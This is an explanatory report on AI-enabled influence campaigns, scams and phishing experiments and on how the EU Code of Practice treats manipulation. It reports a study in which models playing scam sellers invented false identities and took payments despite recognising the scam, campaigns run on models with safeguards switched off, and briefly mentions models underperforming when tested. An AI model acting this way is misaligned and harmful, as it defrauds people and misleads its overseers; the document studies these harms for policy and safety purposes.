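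Chatbots may be a new distribution channel for disinformation. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. A voter who distrusts an anonymous post may well believe the same claim from a search assistant. Chatbots can therefore give an operator some of the credibility that a new website lacks, which is presumably why networks such as Pravda might want chatbots to repeat their claims.

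**Drawing engagement.** Fake accounts can engage with each other without any human noticing. A user of the Malaysian platform requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which would have raised the view count without directly persuading anyone. Conversation with real people is more worrying, and McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview with the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, describes fake accounts that can now converse with people.

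Anthropic found that members of a network it links to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts. The network's own television and radio outlets could reach far more people than these conversations did, but as far as Anthropic knows, the contacts thought they were hearing from the activist, whom they knew.

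AI agents might learn what works in an influence campaign without waiting for a human operator. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) anticipates a move from centrally commanded bots to groups of agents that coordinate and adjust by themselves. Part of this has happened. In the New York Times story *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) cite US officials and security researchers who saw hundreds of agents open fake accounts and post on them with little human involvement. The campaigns were crude. They used Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards switched off, and because these models can be freely downloaded, no developer could have ended the campaigns by banning a customer.

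Operators also need accurate feedback to adapt, and they rarely get it. The Malaysian platform's dashboard counted views that its own fake accounts had generated. A contractor who sells influence has good reason to show the client that number and little reason to find out how many of the views came from voters.

### Production, persuasion and power

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion. On a plain reading of her title, production is what the operator makes, persuasion is a change in what the audience thinks, and power is a change in what people or governments then do. LKM's 8,913 articles are evidence only of production.

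There is little evidence that these campaigns persuade people. Goldstein and DiResta observed in an earlier article that most of the campaigns OpenAI and Meta had exposed had little impact, and warned against mistaking effort for engagement. Anthropic also found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement. But in several cases Anthropic had stopped the operation before it could build an audience, and campaigns that no developer catches may do better.

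A generous estimate of the Burke Institute's reach is 240,000 people, assuming a dozen Telegram channels with 20,000 followers each and no overlap. If the 1 percentage point effect that Velez and colleagues found for a covert chatbot applied to them, 2,400 would change their answer to a policy question. Those 2,400 would be spread over at least five countries, and many of the followers probably joined the channels because they already agreed.

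A campaign may work without changing anyone's mind. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and has influencers spread them, and explained the results in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his family, such as a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

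The false stories were easy to track because their keywords, such as "Cartier", had almost never appeared alongside Zelenskyy's name before. Warren and Linvill's team measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained a story's keyword. In the week after a story appeared, that share averaged about 8%.

This kind of count can't separate people who believed the story from people who mocked or debunked it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have been more successful than most. Their spread depended on influencers, so the result doesn't show that AI-written posts from unknown accounts could do the same.

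Still, it is the best evidence here that a campaign can matter without persuading people. Linvill argues that policymakers may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. A legislator who sees the jewellery story everywhere might vote against aid to Ukraine out of fear of voters who never believed it, although the keyword counts don't show that this has happened.

### Other harms

Changing the subject causes harm through *flooding*, in which false or worthless material takes up attention people would have given to something else. Flooding can work even if it fools no one, because 8,000 posts about jewellery can still take attention away from the war.

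Harassment campaigns can silence critics by deceiving a platform's moderators rather than the public. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes an operation that ran thousands of fake accounts and used them to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. If moderators believe such false complaints, the dissidents lose their accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI learned the size of the wider effort because the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on it.

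The remaining harm is distrust of true material. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a minister recorded taking a bribe can claim the recording is fake. Researchers call this the *liar's dividend*. Brookings' *Propaganda, foreign interference, and generative AI* predicted growing scepticism about whether objective truth exists, and The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (February 2026) described a "crisis of authenticity and trust" that propagandists both cause and exploit. These are expert judgements rather than measurements. Testing them would require showing people genuine footage and finding out whether earlier exposure to fakes made them reject it.

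The Iranian bylines suggest how this damage could spread to people who did nothing wrong. An editor who has published an invented freelancer may stop answering real ones. Publicity can also do harm, because a threat report about a campaign that nobody saw may give the campaign its largest audience and lead those readers to doubt what they read.

### Counting by reach and counting by victim

The MIT AI Risk Initiative includes the words "at scale" in its heading for disinformation but not in its heading for fraud. The difference reflects what investigators can count. They can add up fraud losses because a victim can name the day, the sum and usually the bank. A person who scrolled past a false story about Zelenskyy has no loss to report, and any damage lies in the combined effect on a debate or an election, so investigators estimate the reach of influence operations instead.

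On her website, DiResta describes propaganda, scams, harassment and AI slop as a continuum, though people often treat them as separate problems. The operators' methods support her view. The Kenyan who mass-produced political tweets used the same template to advertise shops, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations side by side.

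Suppose a website copies the look of a national broadcaster and shows a deepfake of the finance minister announcing a state-backed investment with guaranteed returns. The video reaches 400,000 people, and 500 of them pay in £1,000 each. Measured by its victims, this is a fraud that took £500,000 from 500 people, but measured by its reach, it is a false political story that 400,000 people saw. Some viewers who paid nothing may now believe that the minister promotes a swindle.

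If the operator only wants money, the case would count as fraud under the MIT scheme and fall outside OpenAI's definition of an influence operation, because the operator isn't trying to affect politics. If a foreign government runs the identical site to disgrace the minister and also keeps the deposits, the case is both fraud and an influence operation. Viewers couldn't tell the two versions apart, but an AI developer might be able to if the operator had explained the plan to its chatbot.

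The motive affects the labels more than the remedies. In either version the bank should try to freeze the £500,000, and the minister and the broadcaster need a denial that reaches the other 399,500 people. A database that records only the fraud would give nobody a reason to issue that denial, so it should record the losses separately from the number of people reached.

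## Impersonation, phishing and scams

A scam can succeed with a single victim, while an influence operation needs a large audience to matter. AI-assisted scams often combine impersonation and phishing before the scammer takes any money, but each can also happen alone. A prankster who phones a radio station pretending to be the mayor impersonates someone but steals nothing. An attacker who collects a nurse's password through a fake login page has phished her, even if he never uses the password.

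### Two impersonation cases

In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The worker suspected phishing, but then joined a video call and saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All were deepfakes, which the Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made from public footage. The worker sent about HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

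The phishing message failed on its own and made the worker suspicious, but the impersonation on the call overcame that suspicion. Arup later said nobody had compromised its internal systems. The fraudsters didn't need to, because the worker already had the authority to make payments.

Impersonation can also work without AI. In April 2026 the FTC filed a complaint against Innovative Partners, alleging that its operators posed as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. According to the complaint, customers thought they were buying comprehensive cover, but the plans did not provide it. The FTC mentions no deepfakes or other use of AI. Someone already shopping for insurance has less reason for suspicion than a clerk whose boss wants a secret transfer, so a familiar name may be enough to deceive them.

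### From research to payment

Longer scams tend to follow the same sequence. The scammer researches a target, chooses a pretext (a story that explains the contact), makes contact, builds trust, makes a request, and gets the money or access. At Arup, the pretext was the secret transaction, and the scammers used the video call to build trust.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied how criminal organisations divide this work. They interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most of the insiders were low-level workers in compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust. Once a victim was ready, these workers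 handed the conversation to senior staff, who asked for the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. They also used face-swapping software for short video calls. But nobody described an operation in which AI handled the whole relationship. Insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model. Senior staff also made the final request themselves, because one mistake could waste weeks of conversation.

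### Phishing experiments

AI can also research the target and write the first message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 101 volunteers recruited mainly through universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. An AI tool searched the web for each person in its group, wrote a profile, and used it to write an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

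In the control group, which received an adapted ordinary spam email, 12% of people clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a human had improved. Each group had only about 25 people, so the two-point difference amounts to less than one person.

The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate one for each person. The tie at 54% therefore doesn't show that AI writes spear phishing as well as an expert who researches each target.

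Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made the fairer comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For 100 of these employees, a researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email.

| Type of email | Sent | Clicked |
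|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |

AI made no difference to generic emails. Personalisation did, and the human was more than twice as good at it. However, the team used open models that an attacker could run privately, not the strongest ones available, so the 10% may be low for AI. The university had also warned employees that an exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks in every group. (It let the emails through its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on.)

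The AI emails cost about three cents each. At the researchers' upper figure of $150 for the whole AI campaign, each of its 330 clicks cost less than 50 cents. The human spent 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour per click. An attacker who wants one particular person's password might still write the email by hand, but one who would take anybody's has good reason to use AI.

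The employees with the most information online clicked the least, so a long public record doesn't necessarily make someone an easier target. One possible reason is that the models used slightly less of the longer profiles in the emails. These employees may also have been more alert.

Older people are a particular concern because they report large losses to fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent between one and three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4% across the 268 emails. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

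The experiment had no younger group and no human-written emails, so it can't show that age or AI made people more likely to click. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

All three experiments measured clicks, not thefts. Some people who click would leave as soon as the page asked for a password, so a 10% click rate doesn't mean an attacker would get into 10% of the accounts.

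### Cloned voices and long conversations

A familiar voice can build trust in seconds. Bengio and colleagues cite a listening study in which cloned voices had an 80% success rate. That rate measures how well the clones imitated someone, not how many listeners would have sent money. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter crying may be too frightened to question the voice, or he may hang up and call her.

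Reported losses from such calls are small so far. Victims who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams that used a cloned voice of a loved one (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). These victims usually learn that the call was fake when they next speak to the relative, but they may not find out whether a machine or a human mimic produced the voice.

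Scammers who start as strangers have to build trust more slowly, and Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI can do that. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that had a made-up life story and sent short messages with small typos and realistic delays. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

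The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer would probably have done better. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some people may have preferred one to the other. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI is better than professional scammers, but stronger evidence that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week with people who think it is human, although some of them had moments of doubt.

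Such conversations are hard for software to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three popular moderation filters, which flagged none of them. Asking about someone's day and sympathising about a divorce are harmless in themselves, and become part of a fraud only because of a request that may come weeks later.

### Models that run the scam themselves

If AI held the whole conversation, a criminal would no longer need a compound full of workers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), by an employee of the security company F-Secure, tested whether current models would carry out a scam conversation. It used a common marketplace scam in which someone offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with another copy of the same model playing the buyer. No people took part and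 no money was transferred.

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time, without any trick to bypass their safeguards, while Grok 4.7 refused every time. The buyers ranged from credulous to guarded. Guarded buyers wanted to know who the seller was before they paid, and they paid in only 21% of the conversations that went ahead, compared with about 90% for the other buyers. Some sellers responded by inventing a name or a phone number. Kimi K3 gave guarded buyers a false number in 16 conversations and got paid in all of them.

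In 472 conversations, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, reasoned in one conversation that the arrangement was legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, although there was no furniture to deliver. In Squire's view, the models judged their own honesty when they should have considered what the buyer stood to lose.

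Refusals were a poor measure of safety. A test that counted only refusals would rate Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 about the same, because Claude refused only three times and Qwen never did. But Claude agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery in 88 of the 113 conversations it took part in, while Qwen collected money in 89 of 120.

The 61% doesn't estimate how many people would pay, because the buyers were models that knew they were in a simulation, and their instructions made most of them easy to convince. Because the same model played both sides, a suspicious buyer could also make a seller look safer than it is. The evidence that models will play the seller is stronger, because that didn't depend much on the buyer.

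With the four cheapest models, each payment cost less than half a cent. This is consistent with the insiders' claim that trafficked workers were cheaper than AI, since a marketplace scam takes three or four turns and a romance scam takes weeks. But if cost was the main obstacle to automation, that obstacle is probably shrinking.

AI agents can also be the victims of scams. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported scam websites and sent AI agents to them to do tasks such as shopping. The sites deceived the agents in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The agents made payments more readily than they handed over credentials, so a developer that tested only whether its agent protects passwords would miss the more common failure.

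### What the loss figures count

The FBI received just over one million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of them as related to AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
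| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, so the 4.3% is the share of losses in complaints that mention AI, not the share that AI caused. A victim who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages wouldn't mention AI, while a complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" could count even if a human wrote the whole sales pitch.

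The true share of losses involving AI is probably much higher. The FBI puts losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion and attributes most of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If the 34 insiders who used ChatGPT every day were typical of those organisations, AI was involved in several billion dollars of losses. However, much of that money would have been lost without AI, because these operations were already profitable when people wrote all the messages, and no official figure separates out the losses that AI added.

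The FBI also assigns each complaint only one crime type, so its figures don't show how crimes combine. A case like Arup's would probably count as business email compromise, which includes fraud through virtual meetings, rather than phishing or impersonation. Similarly, if a criminal uses a phished password to empty a bank account, the loss can be recorded under another crime type. This may help explain why phishing accounted for 19% of complaints but only 1% of losses.

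Other official figures don't separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The FTC counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, including $3.5 billion from imposter scams. Of that $3.5 billion, nearly $1 billion went to people posing as businesses, about $920 million to people posing as the government, and roughly $1.6 billion to other kinds of imposters. The FTC's impersonation rule doesn't cover scammers who pose as, for example, a relative. Some victims may report to both the FTC and the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals could count some losses twice.

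*UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that UK losses from scams in which victims made the transfer themselves rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. According to the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), losses from investment fraud rose 40% and from romance fraud 23%, while losses to criminals posing as a bank, the police or another organisation fell 12%. This doesn't look like a surge in voice-cloning scams. Perhaps banks and customers have become better at spotting impersonation calls. The figures can't rule out that AI made these calls more convincing, but they show that better impersonation technology doesn't automatically mean higher losses from impersonation.

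beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a much larger estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, which includes $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have scaled up the FBI's figures to allow for victims who don't report, in which case its AI estimate has the same flaw as the original.

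### Manipulation, cyberattack or fraud

A taxonomy or safety framework could classify the Arup case as manipulation, because the fraudsters influenced the worker, as fraud, because they took money, or as a cyberattack, because it began with phishing. The choice affects what a developer tests and who has to prevent the loss or pay for it.

The natural test for manipulation is how well a model can influence someone. Squire describes one such test, MakeMePay, which OpenAI has used. In it, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has just received $100. MakeMePay measures capability, whereas Squire measured willingness. Other researchers measure how much a model helps a human scammer. This is a separate measure because a model that would never pose as a seller might still translate messages for a scammer who does.

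Treating scams as manipulation puts most of the responsibility on the developer, who controls how the model behaves. This approach fits romance-baiting well but ordinary phishing badly, because a fake parcel notice only has to look like the notices people already receive. It can work without winning anyone's trust or changing their mind.

Heiding and colleagues treat phishing as a cyberattack capability, citing an October 2024 White House memorandum that called for better evaluations of whether models can carry out phishing and other cyberattacks. Under this approach, evaluators measure whether people click or give up credentials, and much of the responsibility shifts to the organisation under attack. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute involved in the university experiment, recommends that organisations assume some accounts will fall to personalised phishing and limit what an intruder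 can do next. This helps when a password is stolen, but it would have done little for Arup, whose worker made the transfers with legitimate access.

If the harm of fraud is the loss of money, a test should record what happens to the money, as Squire's did. Banks, payment services, online platforms and telephone companies then share responsibility with developers. Fraud is harder to detect when the victim makes the payment because, as *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains, the device, login and timing can all look normal to the bank.

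Whether the victim made the payment can also determine who bears the loss. In 2023, the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed only 12% of scam payments that victims had authorised and 38% of unauthorised fraud, according to a US Senate investigation cited in the same paper. British victims recover much more. Bacudo reports that they got back 88% of the losses covered by the reimbursement rules for authorised payments, and FF News reports full refunds in more than 98% of unauthorised cases. Victims may therefore be better protected when a thief phishes their password and empties their account than when the thief persuades them to make the same transfer.

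British banks want other companies to share the cost. Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026) reprints a statement from UK Finance calling for enforceable duties on online platforms and telecoms firms, because 66% of these cases start online and 17% through telecoms networks. The banks have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is reasonable. A platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, while a bank may see only a customer who insists on making a payment.

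AI agents make it harder to tell whether a customer authorised a payment. If someone tells an agent to buy a lamp and it pays a fake shop, the customer authorised a purchase but never saw the website. A bank would have to decide whether the payment counts as authorised, and the customer might reasonably blame the agent's developer. The case is also hard to classify as manipulation, because the shop deceived software rather than a person.

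Fraud is probably the best category for deciding who should compensate victims, but it is too narrow for a developer's tests, because a spy who phishes a diplomat's password may never take any money. A developer could test the parts of a scam separately, treating phishing as a cyber capability and weeks of false friendship as manipulation, and checking whether its model will take a stranger's money. A developer that ran only one of these tests could miss a model that fails the others.

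### Likenesses that deceive nobody

AI can depict a real person without impersonating them. If an actor licenses a clone of her voice to an audiobook publisher and the publisher says so on the cover, listeners know what they are hearing. A comedian's deepfake of a prime minister singing about potholes also deceives nobody, even though the prime minister never agreed to it.

Whether a person consented to being imitated is separate from whether the imitation deceives anyone. The actor could also agree to let her clone read out invented customer reviews, which would still deceive people. A scheme based only on consent would allow the fake reviews but not the comedian.

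Iyer (2024) explains in *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* that Marchal and colleagues' list of misuse tactics separates "impersonation", in which AI output poses as a real person and acts for them in real time, from "appropriated likeness", a static depiction such as a fake photo. A fake photo of a celebrity could be a joke or part of an investment scam, so an investigator can't tell from the label whether anyone was deceived. The investigator would also need to know how the creator presented the photo and what viewers understood.

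An honest depiction can also mislead once the information that made it honest is removed. If someone cuts the comedian's name from the pothole song and reposts a few seconds of it, a viewer abroad may take it for a real speech. This is one reason some lawmakers require labels on deepfakes. But labels address only deception. If someone puts a woman's face into a sexual video, she suffers much of the harm even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

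## How European and Californian law treat manipulation and false content

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires deepfakes to be labelled, bans some manipulative AI systems, and makes developers of the most advanced models assess large-scale risks. California also regulates developers of advanced models, but its law covers a shorter list of dangers. None of these rules treats a chatbot's honest error as manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI most clearly distinguishes error from manipulation.

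### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and mitigate that risk. The article leaves most of the detail open, so independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary and lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them.

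The safety chapter applies to very few companies. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be affected. A start-up that trains a small companion chatbot would have no duties under this chapter, however manipulative it was. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

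The institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, also reproduces the Code's text in its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

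The glossary defines neither "strategic" nor "distortion". Strategic influence ordinarily means influence that serves a plan, and this is the closest the definition comes to requiring intent. A propagandist who has a model write the wrong closing time for a polling station in forty voices has such a plan, unlike a chatbot that merely gets the time wrong. The definition does not specify whose plan it must be, so a model pursuing its own goal could also qualify. "Distortion" presumably excludes an honest vaccination campaign, even though persuasion is one of the listed means. The word "human" excludes tricking AI agents, such as using a fake shop to get a shopping agent to pay.

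The Code's focus on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers can leave out individual victims. The finance worker at Arup who sent $25 million to fraudsters was not, on most readings, a high-stakes decision-maker. A lonely person whom a companion app keeps online with guilt-inducing messages also falls outside both groups, unless the app does the same to millions of others. The Code doesn't specify how many people make up a large population or list the decision-makers it covers.

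Any one of the three means is enough. The Code highlights long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but it requires neither, so an openly partisan chatbot could count. The Code's category is therefore broader than accounts of manipulation that require the manipulator to hide something.

The Code defines deception by its effect, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". Its main examples are models that evade oversight, for instance by underperforming when they detect a test, but the glossary states that the Code's lists of examples are never exhaustive. If a chatbot told every user in Portugal the wrong election date by mistake, it would deceive people in the Code's sense, because it would systematically produce false beliefs. This would probably still not be harmful manipulation, because no one planned the error or aimed it at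 the Portuguese. The word "strategic" in the definition of harmful manipulation therefore excludes most of what an intent test excludes in definitions of disinformation.

### Where the Code puts misinformation

The word "misinformation" appears in Appendix 1.3, in a list of propensities that may be sources of systemic risk. One item is a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources of information. It comes between a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as by manipulating people, and discriminatory bias. "False content" appears in Appendix 1.1, as one of many examples that signatories must draw on when they consider what else could go wrong.

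The placement affects what a provider has to do:

| Provider's task | Harmful manipulation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a systemic risk | Always | Only if the provider's own analysis finds that it is one |
| Set measurable tiers of model capability | Yes, with at least one tier that the model has not reached | Not if tiers are unsuitable and the provider sets other criteria |
| Evaluate the model for it | Yes, normally with independent evaluators as well | Only once it counts as a systemic risk, or where it contributes to another one |
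| Hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable | Yes | Only once it counts as a systemic risk |

(The duty to set tiers for manipulation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework, which has none.)

Misinformation can still become a systemic risk under the Code. A provider first lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then examines the nature and sources of each and decides which are systemic. For example, a provider might conclude that its model's tendency to invent voting rules threatens democratic processes, a threat that Appendix 1.1 also mentions.

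The hardest condition for invented facts to meet is that a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Weaker models also invent facts, often more frequently. A provider could argue that its new model reduces the risk because it makes fewer errors than older ones.

A reasonable reply to that argument is that people may trust a more capable model more and check its answers less, so each remaining error could do more harm. The number of users matters too. If 200 million people each asked a health question once a week, and one answer in 10,000 recommended a dangerous dose, the model would give 20,000 dangerous answers a week. Under the Code, signatories are to resolve doubts about the appendix by considering how likely and how severe the harm is, which supports taking such errors seriously, although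 the provider makes the first judgement.

Keeping misinformation out of the specified risks makes some sense, because capability tiers would suit it badly. A model usually becomes more persuasive as it becomes more capable, so a developer can add safeguards when its persuasive ability reaches a certain level. But its error rate usually falls as it becomes more capable, so capability tiers would put the strictest safeguards on the most accurate models. A limit on the error rate would suit misinformation better, and the Code allows providers to set one but doesn't require it.

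Phishing is even further from the category. The Code mentions it only in an appendix on protecting the provider's own systems, where signatories agree to filter suspicious emails so that thieves can't trick the provider's employees into giving them access to the files that make up a model. Phishing written with a model and sent to the public could come under cyber offence if it contributed to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", but a fake parcel notice is unlikely to meet that description.

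### Mass scams and a cloned voice

Suppose a criminal group uses an advanced model to court 300,000 people at once and steer them into fake investments. The deception is planned, unfolds over weeks of conversation and goes unnoticed by the victims, so it fits most of the definition of harmful manipulation. It is unclear whether "targeting large populations" means addressing a public as a whole or deceiving many individuals, because the text supports both readings. The definition mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights only as a possible result of the capabilities it covers, so it doesn't exclude purely financial harm.

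It is less clear whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Cheap models could already play the seller in a simple furniture scam, and in the large university phishing experiment AI made no difference to generic emails. Long, personal scams probably require a more capable model. A provider should therefore include mass romance scams in its manipulation scenarios, but ordinary phishing probably falls outside them. A provider that disagrees about romance scams should at least consider the losses under "economic security", which is among the examples in Appendix 1.1.

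A caller might clone a prime minister's voice and persuade the health minister to cancel an order for vaccines. The call would deceive only one person, but a minister is surely a high-stakes decision-maker, and the Code treats a small number of events with disproportionate consequences as a sign of systemic risk. A single call doesn't spread "at scale across the value chain", as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires. But a provider assesses the risk that anyone with access to its model could make such calls, and that risk could spread.

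The type of model matters more here than the number of victims. A caller can clone a voice with a small specialised tool, whose maker has no duties under the safety chapter. If a human impostor does all the talking through such a tool, the Code probably doesn't apply. An advanced model contributes if it researches the minister, answers unexpected questions and keeps the conversation going, and a provider whose model can do that should test for it.

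### How disinformation and misinformation left the definition

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft of the code to 14 November 2024. In that draft, the European Commission's experts grouped persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and misinformation as a single systemic risk, with election interference, loss of trust in the media and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as examples.

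| Version | Name of the risk | Treatment of false content |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale disinformation and misinformation are part of the risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Neither word is in the definition; hallucination is a propensity |
| Final text, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Misinformation joins hallucination as a propensity; "false content" is an example of a possible risk |

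The first draft also had a field for whether a risk was intentional or unintentional. A provider could have treated deliberate and unintentional falsehoods as the same risk and used this field to distinguish them, much as the MIT repository does. The final list of characteristics has no such field.

The note on changes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) doesn't explain why the drafters removed the two words, but the draft's new criteria for choosing risks suggest a reason. A risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and providers had to be able to assess it. Large-scale misinformation fits the first criterion poorly because weak models also make mistakes, and it fits the second poorly because much of the harm depends on who repeats a false claim.

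The change affected disinformation less than misinformation. The second draft still covered "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns", which would include most organised disinformation, and the final definition covers strategic deception of large populations. The change mainly excluded false content that spreads without a plan, such as a rumour that begins with a chatbot's mistake.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the list had shrunk from six risks to four, and misinformation was among those dropped. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) complained that the list included neither discrimination nor privacy, although the AI Act mentions both. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from a company that hosts AI models, objected instead that cyber offence was by far the most concrete of the four remaining risks. Adding misinformation back would have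 made the list broader, as CDT wanted, but also vaguer.

The final definition also omits election interference, which the first two drafts named. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found them too vague to cover the risks to elections and civic participation. Democratic processes are also an example in Appendix 1.1, so its complaint that democracy appears only under harmful manipulation isn't quite right. But neither passage specifies which threats to elections a provider should test for.

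More precise wording might not have solved this. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* argued that the version that did name large-scale election interference still left providers considerable room to decide when manipulation had reached that level. A scenario with a number, such as 100,000 voters receiving a false polling date, would reduce that room. Naming the threat without a number would mostly ensure that providers thought about elections.

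The Code relies on each provider to write scenarios that make its definitions concrete. In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the EU's AI Office discussed how to write them for manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered the settings in which people encounter AI influence, including chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. The scenarios would guide how developers test their models.

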